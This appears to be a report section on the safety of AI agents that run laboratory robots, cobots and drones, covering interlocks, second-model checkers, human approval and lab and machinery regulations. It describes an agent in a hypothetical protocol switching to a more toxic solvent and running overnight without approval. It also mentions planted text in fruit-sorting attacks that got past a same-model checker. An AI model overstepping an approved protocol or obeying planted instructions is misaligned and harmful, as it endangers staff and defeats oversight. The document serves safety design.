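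A hardwired interlock works without the program. A switch on an enclosure door can cut power to the arm whenever the door is open, whatever the orchestrator has commanded. Passive devices are simpler still. Safe-SDL gives the example of a relief valve on a pressure vessel, which opens even if the whole control system has failed. Because these parts do little, engineers can test them thoroughly and, where people's safety depends on them, build them to a stated level of reliability. But a door switch can't stop an arm behind a closed door from adding the wrong chemical.

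An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger and reaching the button. If that takes 2 seconds, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre before it begins to brake. Stopping the motors doesn't stop a chemical reaction, and a badly designed stop could make things worse by cutting power to a cooling pump. The designer has to decide for each device whether it is safer on or off.

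DroneServer accepts emergency commands to land or return without confirmation, to avoid delaying a drone's recovery, but it requires confirmation before cutting the motors. During testing, the developers discovered that they had protected the ordinary command for cutting the motors but not the version inside the emergency-stop tool, which they have since fixed. A barrier should cover every command that produces the same physical action.

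### A second language model as the checker

The barriers described so far enforce written rules. A language model could also detect a problem that no rule covers, for example that a protocol heats a sample labelled "keep frozen". In the AEGIS tests, models caught faults that pattern-matching with the same rules missed. Wang and colleagues also suggest adding a language model to their filter to flag hazards that numerical limits can't express.

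The main objection to having a second model check commands is that both models may make the same mistake. Suppose an orchestrator issues one dangerous command in every 1,000, and a checker misses 5% of dangerous commands in tests. If their mistakes were unrelated, one command in 20,000 would be dangerous and get through. But if one model misjudges a command, another is more likely to misjudge it too. If the checker misses half of the orchestrator's own mistakes, the figure rises to one in 2,000.

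Bensalem and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar situation or a malicious prompt may defeat every safety layer that relies on the same model. Using different models helps only partly, because they share much of their training data and receive the same plan. Bensalem and colleagues suggest checking motion with a physical model that has nothing in common with the language model.

Planted text can also mislead both models if both read it. In the fruit-sorting attacks, a second check by the same model stopped most but not all of the planted notes, so an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. A checker that receives only the authorised task and the proposed command, without the photographs or documents the orchestrator has read, would be harder for planted text to reach, but it would also have less information for recognising a hazard.

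A language model's decision is harder to reproduce than a fixed rule's, and an update to the model can change it. Wang and colleagues say their filter decides consistently because no language model is involved in the approval process.

These arguments support letting a model object to commands but not approve them. It could block a command or refer it to a person, but never overrule a validator, raise a limit or issue a token. If the model wrongly accepted a command, the other barriers would be as strong as before. Mistaken objections would still waste time, and could be dangerous if they left a drone hovering on a low battery or a reaction heating up. Each refusal therefore needs a safe fallback that doesn't depend on either model.

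## How much can human approval catch?

Some of the technical barriers refer unclear cases to a person. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a person's presence achieves little unless they receive the relevant evidence, have time to assess it, understand the alternatives and can actually refuse. Four common arrangements meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time to decide | What they can notice | What they will probably miss |
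|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every command | One command, such as a transfer from A1 to A2 | As long as the machine can safely wait | An odd volume, the wrong device | Missing steps, effects that build up |
| Approve a plan | A whole program or route | Minutes or hours before the start | Steps in the wrong order, the wrong field on a map | A deck or room that differs from the plan |
| Approve limits for a campaign | A goal, method, list of samples and budget | Minutes or days before the start | The wrong method, an excessive budget | Poor choices within the limits |
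| Watch, with the power to stop | Video, readings and a log | Seconds for an arm or drone, often minutes for a reaction | A spill, a drone off its route | Fast events, wrong results that look normal |

A person who sees every command can still miss problems. In the earlier example of the overflowing well, they would have approved three sensible additions of 150 microlitres each. They could have caught the third only if the screen also showed how much the well already held.

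A plan shows all the steps together, but a missing step is hard to notice. The systems engineer who helped AutoLabs knew the robot well and still didn't notice that the stirring commands were missing. A checklist that asks where each mixture gets stirred would have given the engineer something specific to look for.

How long a person watching has to act depends on the process. If a reaction at 60 °C warms by 5 °C a minute and becomes dangerous at 80 °C, they have four minutes. Someone who checks every ten minutes could easily miss the rise.

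### The Toronto campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published on 20 November 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of approval by limits. Researchers at the University of Toronto wanted to know which oxidant would best turn p-toluidine into an orange dye. The agent proposed a 28-well experiment, with six oxidant systems at four strengths plus four controls, and chemists reviewed it.

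People then prepared the whole plate by hand, including the pipetting and filtering. The agent's job was to choose the order in which an instrument measured the wells, interpret the results and decide which measurements to repeat. The instrument separates a mixture and measures the masses of its molecules.

The agent needed two permissions. The first was a one-time approval of the campaign. A card on the researcher's screen listed the goal, the measurement method, the permitted wells and the maximum number of injections, each of which puts one small sample into the instrument. The agent had written the goal from the researcher's message, so the researcher also had to check that the agent had understood the request. The second was a separate switch that let the agent run the instrument. The researcher could turn it off at any time, and this would take effect before the agent next changed anything.

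The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Refusals |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on execution | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

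Six of these refusals stopped repeated requests, which a person approving commands one at a time could easily have missed. When the switch was off, the agent posted its request in the project room and waited for the researcher.

The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. During that time, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign, so the software had little or nothing to refuse while the agent worked alone. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its budget, so the campaign didn't test those two limits. Nobody used the emergency stop, which would have blocked further submissions but let an injection already under way finish.

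The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as failed sample transfers. It ranked potassium permanganate far above the other oxidants, and a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software gave the same result. Three chemists reviewed its identification of the dye and found it consistent with the evidence.

This is good evidence that an agent can measure samples for hours within approved limits. But the stakes were low, since each injection normally used 0.2 microlitres and a bad choice would mostly have wasted instrument time. An agent that mixed the oxidants itself could do much more damage in eight hours.

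### A limit that changed without a new approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval process.

The change did no harm. The researcher wanted it, and the campaign used 20 injections, which the original limit would also have allowed. But the change shows that the approval card protected the limit only as long as nobody changed the record behind it. The software compares each request with the number in the record, and it would have enforced 300 as strictly as 30. The design doesn't let the agent change its own limits, but that protection depends on who can write to the record, so a laboratory has to control access to the record as carefully as access to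 the instrument.

A better interface would show an amendment card with the old and new limits, the reason for the change and the approver's name. The validator would then reject any limit without a matching approval. The token system at Duke and Maryland does something similar for commands, where changing one number invalidates the token.

The budget also left out 12 of the instrument's 32 injections, counting only the 20 made within the campaign. The agent submitted 11 of the 12 uncounted injections before the researcher approved the campaign. A limit meant to protect a scarce sample would have to count all 32.

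A generous budget may also change how an agent works. The Toronto team later ran 23 simulated campaigns in which Claude Opus 5 chose wells and received the stored measurements. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection when budgets were tight, but when it had enough budget for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at its 21st. The team ran only one campaign with that larger budget, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, whoever approves a budget should also say whether the agent is meant to find the best result quickly or measure everything.

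### A question at the University of Washington

At the University of Washington, the agent watching the DNA-copying reaction follows a curve of accumulated DNA that grows with each cycle of heating and cooling. It looks for the point at which the reaction should end. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, it then asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. Anthropic's summary omits this question and describes an agent that halts the procedure at the right moment.

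The difference matters because the question gives the researcher a chance to catch a misread curve. They have one decision to make, and the evidence is already on a graph. Each further cycle probably gives them a minute or two, which is enough time to look properly if they are available. They could still miss a problem that the curve doesn't show, such as the wrong sample in the tube.

Neither account reports how often the agent asked, how often the researcher disagreed or what happened if nobody answered. Letting the reaction continue might produce too many copies for the next step, while stopping early might produce too few. The laboratory has to choose the safer default for each experiment in advance, because the researcher may be asleep when the agent asks.

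### Why people approve bad commands

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much and look too little for evidence against it. It can affect even the first request of the day. Approval fatigue develops gradually, as people who have approved many harmless requests start approving new ones without reading them.

There is little direct evidence about how well people supervise agents that control machines. The Toronto team counted the software's refusals but didn't test whether a researcher would notice a bad proposal. QuEra reports that its laser specialist more than once stopped Claude from pursuing ideas that looked right but weren't. A validator would probably have allowed those ideas, so the specialist's supervision was useful. But QuEra doesn't report how many bad ideas the specialist missed.

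If a person had approved each of the 465 tool calls in Toronto, at 20 seconds per call, the approvals would have taken more than two and a half hours. Many tool calls only read or analyse data. Requiring approval only for the 31 injections the agent submitted would have meant far fewer decisions.

If one command in 200 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.5% of the time, so a laboratory can't learn much from a reviewer's accuracy about whether they are paying attention. It could instead put known mistakes into a simulated queue and count how many each reviewer rejects. If a reviewer approves 6 of 20 planted mistakes, the laboratory shouldn't rely on that reviewer's approval to protect people or irreplaceable samples.

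Automatic warnings can reduce the number of requests a person has to read, but after many false alarms the reviewer may well dismiss a real warning too. Suppose software checks 1,000 commands, of which 5 are bad. If it flags all 5 and also 5% of the harmless ones, the reviewer receives about 55 warnings, and only one in 11 is real.

The model's explanation can also mislead a reviewer, as GPT-4o-mini's could have done in the speed-limit test. An approval screen should therefore show the actual tool call, along with a current sensor reading or photograph that didn't pass through the model. When an existing plan changes, the screen should highlight the differences, because few people will spot one altered volume in a program they have already read.

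### One operator and many drones

Approving each drone's actions separately works only if the drones don't all need attention at once. If each of N drones needs t seconds of attention every T seconds, the operator is busy for this fraction of the time:

N × t / T

Ten drones that each need 20 seconds of attention every 5 minutes keep the operator busy 67% of the time. Fifteen would take up all of the operator's time, leaving none for radio calls, weather or surprises.

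The average doesn't show how bad the worst moments can be. If interference affects all ten drones at once, an operator who needs 20 seconds for each won't reach the last one for 3 minutes. At 10 metres per second, that drone could fly 1.8 kilometres before then. The operator needs a command that makes the whole fleet hover or return, and each drone needs a fallback that works without the operator's response.

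Operators of large drone shows can't watch 500 drones individually, so they rely on summaries. In Orlando, the drones showed green even though they hadn't received their final flight paths. A useful summary would have listed separately how many drones had the current flight paths, the correct position and enough battery.

Seeing a problem isn't enough if the next step starts anyway, as it did at Docklands. If the software had waited for the pilot's approval before sending the drones to the show area, the pilot would have had time to act.

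### How often should the agent ask?

The case for frequent approval is that people can recognise problems nobody has written a rule for, such as the bubbles at Genentech. An approval request before the first retry might have prevented the extra foam, if the person answering knew how protein solutions behave.

Requiring frequent approval can also delay work. QuEra's experiments sat idle overnight because no one had answered the agent's request. noze calls this a real trade-off rather than a defect to fix quickly. People who are asked too often may also start approving by reflex.

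Asking rarely leaves more of the judgement to the model, as in Carnegie Mellon's unaided rerun.

The trade publication GEN reports that Le Cong, a Stanford researcher and co-founder of the laboratory-AI project LabOS, recommends adding this sentence to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This rule is a sensible starting point because it covers actions that nobody thought to forbid. But conventional software should enforce it by holding any action that isn't in the approved protocol until a person approves it.

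Cong's rule also depends on how much the protocol covers. If the protocol includes "repeat failed measurements", the agent may repeat them all night, but if it doesn't mention repeats, the agent will wake someone for every blocked tip. The agent should ask rarely about minor, reversible actions and always about those that could injure someone, use up something irreplaceable or change the purpose of the work.

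### Deciding in advance which departures need a person

A laboratory or plant can begin with its approved procedure and list the ways in which a run might depart from it. For each one, it should consider whether somebody could get hurt, whether the action is reversible, what it uses up and whether the results would still answer the original question. The rules could look like this:

| Departure | The agent may continue | A person must decide |
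|---|---|---|
| Repeat a measurement | Up to two repeats from a plentiful sample | Any repeat that uses an irreplaceable sample |
| Retry after a fault | Once, if a sensor confirms that nothing moved | After a spill, a collision or a second fault |
| Change a concentration | Within a range approved for this experiment | Outside that range, or after the comparison has begun |
| Use a different part in a cobot cell | If the part and its grip are on the approved list | If the weight, shape or tool is new |
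| Change a drone's route | To skip a point or return early | To enter a new area or fly closer to people |

These limits are examples, and each site would need its own. They should be numbers or lists that software can check, because a rule like "ask before any significant change" leaves the model to decide what is significant.

One action may need several permissions. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* separates the Carnegie Mellon rerun into judging whether the curve was good enough, using a fresh plate and changing the concentration. A laboratory could let an agent judge the curve but require a person to approve the new plate. It could also approve one extra plate and a range of concentrations in advance, so the rerun could go ahead at night without waking anyone.

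An approval list should classify commands by their physical effect, because their names are a poor guide to which ones need approval. A command called "read" may only fetch a temperature, or it may start a measurement that uses up part of the sample.

Each approval rule also needs a named person to answer, a deadline, and a safe action if no answer comes. For a drone, the deadline has to leave enough battery to fly home. The person who answers needs to know the work, since a night guard can confirm that a room is empty but probably can't judge a dose-response curve.

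Finally, the laboratory should test the rules before letting the agent run unsupervised. Staff could use dyed water to trigger each departure on purpose and check that the machine pauses, the right person receives the question, and a refusal stops the action. They should also leave the question unanswered to see what the machine does. The Toronto team hasn't yet tested a campaign in which a predefined problem pauses the work until a person decides whether to resume, but it lists such a test among its next steps.

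## How do laboratory safety rules apply?

Since 1990, the main US safety rule for chemistry laboratories has required employers to state in writing when an operation or procedure needs prior approval. Like most laboratory rules, it places duties on people and applies to the work regardless of who or what wrote the protocol. Existing rules therefore cover a protocol written by an orchestrator, but those rules rely on somebody knowing when a protocol changes.

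### Who holds the duties

OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* covers work with containers that one person can easily and safely handle, as long as the work isn't part of a production process. Many self-driving laboratories would fit this description. The rule exempts uses that can't expose employees to the chemicals, but an enclosed liquid handler would rarely qualify, because people still load the reagents and empty the waste.

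The employer is mainly responsible and must write a chemical hygiene plan, which sets out the procedures, equipment and working practices that protect staff from hazardous chemicals. The employer must also carry out the plan, review it at least once a year and appoint a chemical hygiene officer to give technical guidance. The officer must be an employee with suitable training or experience, so a language model can't hold the post.

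OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory Appendix); Technical Amendment* (2013) also offers advice for the principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory. The investigator should have overall responsibility for chemical hygiene there and review each procedure for safety problems before assigning it to someone else. If an orchestrator writes a procedure and sends it straight to a liquid handler, nobody assigns it to anyone, so the review may never happen.

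Genetic work often also involves an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews the use of recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. Under the April 2024 edition of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines, this committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

Each AI-written protocol needs a named person who has read it, understands the hazards and can stop the run. If the agent may change the protocol, that person must also approve the range of changes in advance. A remote laboratory, where customers send experiments over a network, can't pass its duties to the customer. It employs the people who load the deck, so it has to protect them from whatever the customer's agent has designed.

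### Laws, funding conditions, standards and local rules

Laboratory rules differ in whom they bind and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Rule | Kind | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA laboratory standard | US law | Employers whose staff use hazardous chemicals in laboratories |
| Chemical hygiene plan | Local rules that the law requires | The employer that wrote it |
| OSHA's appendix | Advice | Nobody |
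| COSHH regulations | British law | Employers whose staff may be exposed to hazardous substances |
| Federal Select Agent Program | US law | Holders of listed dangerous pathogens and toxins |
| NIH Guidelines | Funding condition | Institutions with NIH support for recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA research |
| US biosafety manual, which describes the biosafety levels | Advice, unless a funder or employer adopts it | Nobody directly |
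| IEC 61010-2-081 | Voluntary standard | Manufacturers that choose it or whose customers demand it |

A privately funded company with no dangerous pathogens may have few binding biosafety rules. Legis1 (2026) summarises a July report from the Congressional Research Service, which found no single federal law enforcing biosafety and biosecurity beyond the Federal Select Agent Program. Outside that program, oversight is a mix of guidance and industry self-governance.

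The employer writes the chemical hygiene plan, and federal law then requires the employer to carry it out. If the plan requires a chemist's approval before an agent changes a solvent, skipping that approval could break the law.

The last standard in the table concerns the machine. IEC's *Safety requirements for electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use* (2019) applies to automatic and semi-automatic equipment that does all or part of a process without manual intervention, which includes liquid handlers. A certificate is evidence about the machine as built, but the manufacturer can't assess every mixture that an orchestrator might later put on the deck.

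### A protocol that changes after approval

Suppose a chemist approves a protocol for purifying a compound in 24 samples, to be run during the working day. The solvent is ethyl acetate, and the samples are washed with sodium hydroxide at 0.1 moles per litre. In the afternoon the agent finds impurities and raises the sodium hydroxide to 1 mole per litre. Strong base breaks down ethyl acetate, so the agent also switches to dichloromethane, another solvent the robot has in stock. It then repeats the work until three in the morning. All the volumes are within the liquid handler's limits.

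Replacing ethyl acetate with dichloromethane changes the risk most. OSHA's exposure limit, averaged over eight hours, is 400 parts per million for ethyl acetate and 25 for dichloromethane. The employer has to keep staff below the lower limit whether or not anyone approved the switch. The World Health Organization's cancer agency also classes dichloromethane as probably carcinogenic, and the laboratory standard requires extra protection for work with many such substances. But the standard requires prior approval only if the employer's own plan does. OSHA recommends, but does not require, a risk assessment before any laboratory work, covering the amounts and conditions of use.

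In Britain, under the *Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002* (COSHH), an employer can't carry out work that may expose staff to a hazardous substance without first assessing the risk. The employer must review the assessment "forthwith" after a significant change in the work, which almost certainly includes changing to a much more toxic solvent.

The higher concentration is harder to judge. The British assessment has to consider the amount of each substance, but neither the British regulation nor the US standard gives a figure for a significant change. A laboratory could use chemical classifications to set one. European rules class sodium hydroxide solutions as corrosive from 2%, which is about 0.5 moles per litre. The agent's change crosses that threshold, since 1 mole per litre is about 4%, but a change from 0.1 to 0.11 moles per litre would not.

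Neither the US standard nor the British regulation on assessments specifically covers continuing a run overnight. The British employer would need a new review if the longer run significantly changed the work or gave reason to doubt the assessment. The closest US provisions are again advice from OSHA, which recommends that staff follow assigned work schedules unless the supervisor authorises a deviation, and that nobody perform unauthorised experiments.

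Both rules also focus on health. In this standard, OSHA defines a chemical as hazardous if it can harm health or displace oxygen, and separate British regulations cover fire and explosion. Dichloromethane is much harder to ignite than ethyl acetate, so an agent could call the switch a safety improvement and be right about fire. A reviewer who read only that explanation could miss the greater danger from the vapour.

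An employer has to know about a change to review it, so the agent could pause to ask before making one and leave the samples in a safe condition until someone answers. Or the laboratory could assess a range of conditions beforehand, for example either solvent, sodium hydroxide up to 1 mole per litre, and runs by day or night. The agent could then change all three within that range without a new assessment, provided the precautions suited the worst permitted case.

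A hazard may come from a combination of substances. Acetone and chloroform are both common solvents, but they can react violently when a strong base is present. A table of incompatible pairs could miss this hazard because it involves three substances. The British assessment has to cover the health risk from exposure to several substances together.

The manufacturer's manual also limits how a laboratory can use a machine. IEC 61010-1, the general standard for laboratory equipment, requires the manual to warn that using the machine in a way the manufacturer hasn't specified may impair its protection. If the manual doesn't allow dichloromethane, the laboratory shouldn't rely on the machine's certificate for a run that uses that solvent.

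### When the change is biological

Biosafety levels run from 1, for organisms not known to cause disease in healthy adults, to 4, for dangerous pathogens that often have no treatment. Each level combines working practices, equipment and building features. A liquid handler could run the same program at several levels, because the level depends on what is in the tubes and what people do with it. The validator may receive only the command "transfer 10 microlitres from tube 7", so it needs an inventory that records the organism and the approved level.

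The NIH Guidelines are stricter about changes than OSHA's standard. If genetic work needs the committee's approval before it starts, the principal investigator also needs approval before modifying it. An agent that replaces the inserted gene or the host organism without approval could therefore put the investigator in breach overnight. A committee can't meet after every round of an automated campaign, so it would have to approve a defined set of genes and hosts beforehand, and the software would hold any experiment outside that set.

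Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a newer funding condition, set by a US policy dated 20 July 2026. The policy bars federal money for biological-agent research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain dangerous outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible, when the consequences for society could be serious. Institutions must evaluate all proposed and ongoing life-sciences research, and a breach can make them ineligible for funding for up to five years.

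Because the policy uses the word "achieves", it could apply to a self-driving laboratory if the agent's later experiments drifted towards a prohibited outcome, even though nobody had intended it. A review of the original proposal might not catch the drift. The institution would need to check new designs during the campaign, or restrict the organisms and changes so tightly that the agent couldn't reach such an outcome.

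### Running with nobody at the bench

The most specific advice on unattended work is in OSHA's appendix. Staff should leave the lights on, post signs identifying the experiment and its hazardous substances, and give an emergency contact. If possible, other workers should inspect the operation periodically. Some hazards may also need special precautions or alert systems. The appendix separately advises against working alone.

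These rules assume that someone will pass by. In the example, a person walking past at midnight would read "ethyl acetate" on the door, because the chemist posted the sign before the agent changed the solvent. The waste bottle would also have the wrong label, and most laboratories collect chlorinated solvents such as dichloromethane separately. A screen on the door that updates from the robot's inventory would solve part of the problem. The orchestrator should also be unable to send a liquid to a bottle whose label doesn't match it.

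Leaving a laboratory empty overnight reduces exposure to leaks during the night, but vapour can build up and increase exposure in the morning. If 50 millilitres of dichloromethane leaked and evaporated in a sealed 60-cubic-metre room, its concentration in the air would be about 320 parts per million, almost 13 times OSHA's eight-hour limit. Normal ventilation would remove most of the vapour, but if the fans had also failed, the first person to open the door could breathe it in. The laboratory needs a gas detector or an airflow alarm outside the room, and a person on call who can respond to it.

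The OSHA standard requires employers to make sure that nobody removes or defaces the labels on incoming containers. Its appendix, which is only advisory, recommends identifying the contents of every other container too, including beakers and reaction vessels. A 96-well plate has no space for 96 labels. A barcode can link the plate to a list of its contents, but the list has to change whenever the agent changes what is in a well, and people need to be able to read it even when the network is down.

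The rules also cover new substances. If a laboratory makes a chemical for its own use and knows its composition, the employer must determine whether the chemical is hazardous. If the process creates a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume the by-product is hazardous. A self-driving laboratory that searches for new materials may make dozens of such by-products in a night, and this duty applies to each of them.

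An overnight change of solvent can also make a technician's training out of date. Employers must train staff before any assignment involving a new exposure situation, and that training must cover how to recognise a release, for example by its appearance or smell. A technician who arrives at eight to empty a bottle of dichloromethane may have been trained only for ethyl acetate. Their thin nitrile gloves would give very little protection, since dichloromethane passes through them within minutes. Even if the employer's plan doesn't require approval for the new solvent, the technician needs the training before handling the waste, and the system should hold the waste for someone who has had it.

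### Reconstructing what happened

Workplace law requires little of the record that an investigator would need. The OSHA standard's record-keeping clause covers measurements of employees' exposure and their medical consultations and examinations. In Britain, employers with five or more staff must record the significant findings of each assessment. Inspectors and safety representatives must be able to examine this record, according to *Frequently asked questions* from HSE, the British safety regulator. Neither the OSHA clause nor the British duty requires employers to log the robot's commands.

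If US drug rules require a laboratory to keep certain records and it does so electronically, it generally needs an audit trail showing when each change was made. A university laboratory doing basic research may have no such duty.

To reconstruct the night in the example, an investigator would need records from several places.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What had the chemist approved? | The signed protocol, its assessment and any permitted changes |
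| Why did the agent change it? | The measurements and messages the agent received, its instructions and the model's version |
| What did it request? | Every tool call, including those the validator refused |
| What did the machine do? | The controller's log and sensor readings |
| What was in each container? | Barcode scans, batch numbers and a photograph of the deck |
| Did anyone intervene? | Approvals, door openings and manual changes |

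The devices' clocks also have to agree. If the liquid handler's clock is two minutes behind the orchestrator's, the logs could show the robot dispensing a liquid before anyone had requested it.

Storing the record is a small problem. If each tool call and its result take 5 kilobytes, 2,000 calls need 10 megabytes. Ten hours of video at 2 megabits per second take about 9 gigabytes. Preventing both the orchestrator and users from altering the record afterwards is harder.

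### Orders for synthetic DNA

Many biology laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and some make it on site with a benchtop synthesiser. Screening means checking the ordered sequence for links to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checking the customer. Screening matters more as agents get better at using biological design software, because it can stop a dangerous order even if the model failed to refuse the request.

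On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy called NSTM-6. Laboratories with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the US standards institute NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report any order the software flags, and keep their records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

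The new synthesisers must reject any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This works like an interlock, since the machine rejects unauthorised jobs whether a person or an orchestrator sent them. A laboratory can also restrict its orchestrator to ordering DNA from certified suppliers. It has a strong reason to, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution and lead to up to five years without federal funding.

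The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other criticisms from a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that orders shorter than 50 units escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new synthesisers. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back older machines but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

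Closing the funding gap would take legislation. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, a January 2026 bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and extend the duty to every supplier, whoever the customer is. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories of an open letter in favour of mandatory screening include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA makers' support is more telling because they would have to do the screening.

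The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on nucleic acid synthesis screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares their efforts. Hopkins expects that, even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt US requirements to keep access to the US market.

### Customers of remote laboratories

As of early December 2026, no US rule appears to require remote laboratories in general to screen customers and experiments the way certified suppliers must screen DNA orders. When a laboratory buys DNA for a customer, the supplier may therefore check the laboratory but learn nothing about the person who designed the experiment.

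*Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from ASPR in the US health department, covers part of this gap. It recommends that suppliers and intermediaries verify each recipient of DNA that contains a sequence of concern, and that everyone involved keep records of its transfer. But the guidance is voluntary, and a customer could ask for risky work with material that never went through a DNA supplier.

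A remote laboratory still has to assess the danger to its own staff, so it has a reason to read each protocol. That assessment may reveal a toxic product or a dangerous organism, but it won't show who the customer is or why they want the result. The laboratory would have to verify identities separately. It would also have to compare each customer's orders over time, because a harmful project could be split into several experiments that each look ordinary.

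### Proposals for self-driving laboratories

Most proposals specific to self-driving laboratories come from researchers who build or study them. The Toronto team suggests a chemical hazard assessment, but employers in Britain already have to do most of this for hazardous work. Zhang and colleagues propose marking irreversible operations, and *Molecular LLM Agents* recommends keeping records of errors and interventions, neither of which OSHA's standard requires.

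US laboratories could adopt these ideas now through their chemical hygiene plans. OSHA recommends updating the chemical hygiene programme whenever a laboratory introduces a new process, chemical or piece of equipment, and adding an orchestrator is a good reason to update it. For the protocol in the example, the plan could require the named chemist's approval before the agent uses an unlisted solvent, raises the sodium hydroxide concentration above 0.5 moles per litre or runs after 6 p.m., all of which a validator can check.

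## How do machinery safety rules apply?

Laboratory rules mostly bind the employer, while machinery rules also bind the companies that build a machine. Those companies have to assess the machine's risks before anyone uses it. Their assessment starts from a description of the machine's job, and an orchestrator may change that job several times a day.

### From intended use to validation

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine design, sets out how to assess risk. The designer first describes the machine's limits: its intended use, the space it needs, the people near it, and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as reaching in to free a jammed part. The designer then lists the hazards, including those during cleaning and repair, and estimates each risk from how bad the injury could be and how likely it is.

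The designer then reduces the risks in a fixed order. The first step is to remove hazards where possible, for example by choosing a lighter arm or moving a post that could trap someone. Guards, scanners and interlocks protect people from the remaining hazards, and warnings and training come last. Finally, somebody validates the protection by checking that it works on the real machine.

Validating a conventional robot cell includes testing its task program. An engineer runs the program, measures how far the arm travels after a stop command, and places a force gauge between the arm and each place where it could trap a hand. If an orchestrator writes a new program for every job, those measurements apply to a path that the arm may never follow again.

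The integrator, the company that assembles the cell, can instead validate the worst case the orchestrator could command. To do this, it measures the stopping distance with the heaviest permitted load, at full reach and the highest permitted speed.

Trapping is harder to handle this way, because each new path can create a new place to trap a hand. The integrator could keep the arm well away from every fixed surface, or assume that a trap could occur anywhere. In the earlier example, allowing for a trapped forearm reduced the permitted speed to between 33% and 41% of its normal value, so assuming traps everywhere would slow the whole cell. Either choice gives up some of the flexibility that made the orchestrator attractive.

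### From cobots to collaborative applications

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, both with 2025 editions. Part 1 covers the robot and is mainly for its manufacturer. Part 2 covers the robot's application and the cell around it, and is mainly for the integrator. The US version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

The new editions refer to "collaborative applications" and no longer treat "cobot" as a kind of robot, because the same arm can be safe in one job and dangerous in another. Manufacturing Dive reports that before people work beside a cobot, a company needs a risk assessment for the particular application, covering the tool, workpiece, layout and control system as well as the arm.

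Assessing each application suits an orchestrator badly. A certificate for an arm stays valid whatever program the arm runs, but an assessment of an application is valid only while the application stays within its description. The description can be broad, for example "move any of these 40 parts, with either of these two grippers, anywhere in this area, at up to 0.5 metres per second", but somebody still has to assess everything it allows.

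The 2025 editions also extend the assessment to cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. An orchestrator is a new route into the cell, so the integrator has to show that nobody can use it to change a speed limit or switch off a scanner. Password-protecting the safety configuration does little to prevent this if the orchestrator has the password.

### Performance levels

Scanners and speed limits can themselves fail. ISO 13849 grades the safety functions of a control system from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

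| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 to 3 in a million | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 3 in a million to 1 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The level a function needs depends on whether the injury would heal or be permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they could get out of the way. If a machine could cause permanent injury and people are often near it, the function needs level d when they have a fair chance of avoiding the danger and level e when they don't.

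Many safety functions on industrial robots have to reach level d, usually with a Category 3 structure. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the function, and the system should detect the fault by the next time the function is needed, wherever reasonably practicable. Designers usually meet these requirements with two channels that check each other.

Language models fall far short of these figures. In the speed-limit test described earlier, the best result was no violations in 500 commands, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% per command. At one command a minute, that would mean a violation about every three hours. Level d allows at most one dangerous failure every 114 years on average. Proving such a rate by testing alone would take about 340 years of operation without a failure, and the provider would replace the model long before then.

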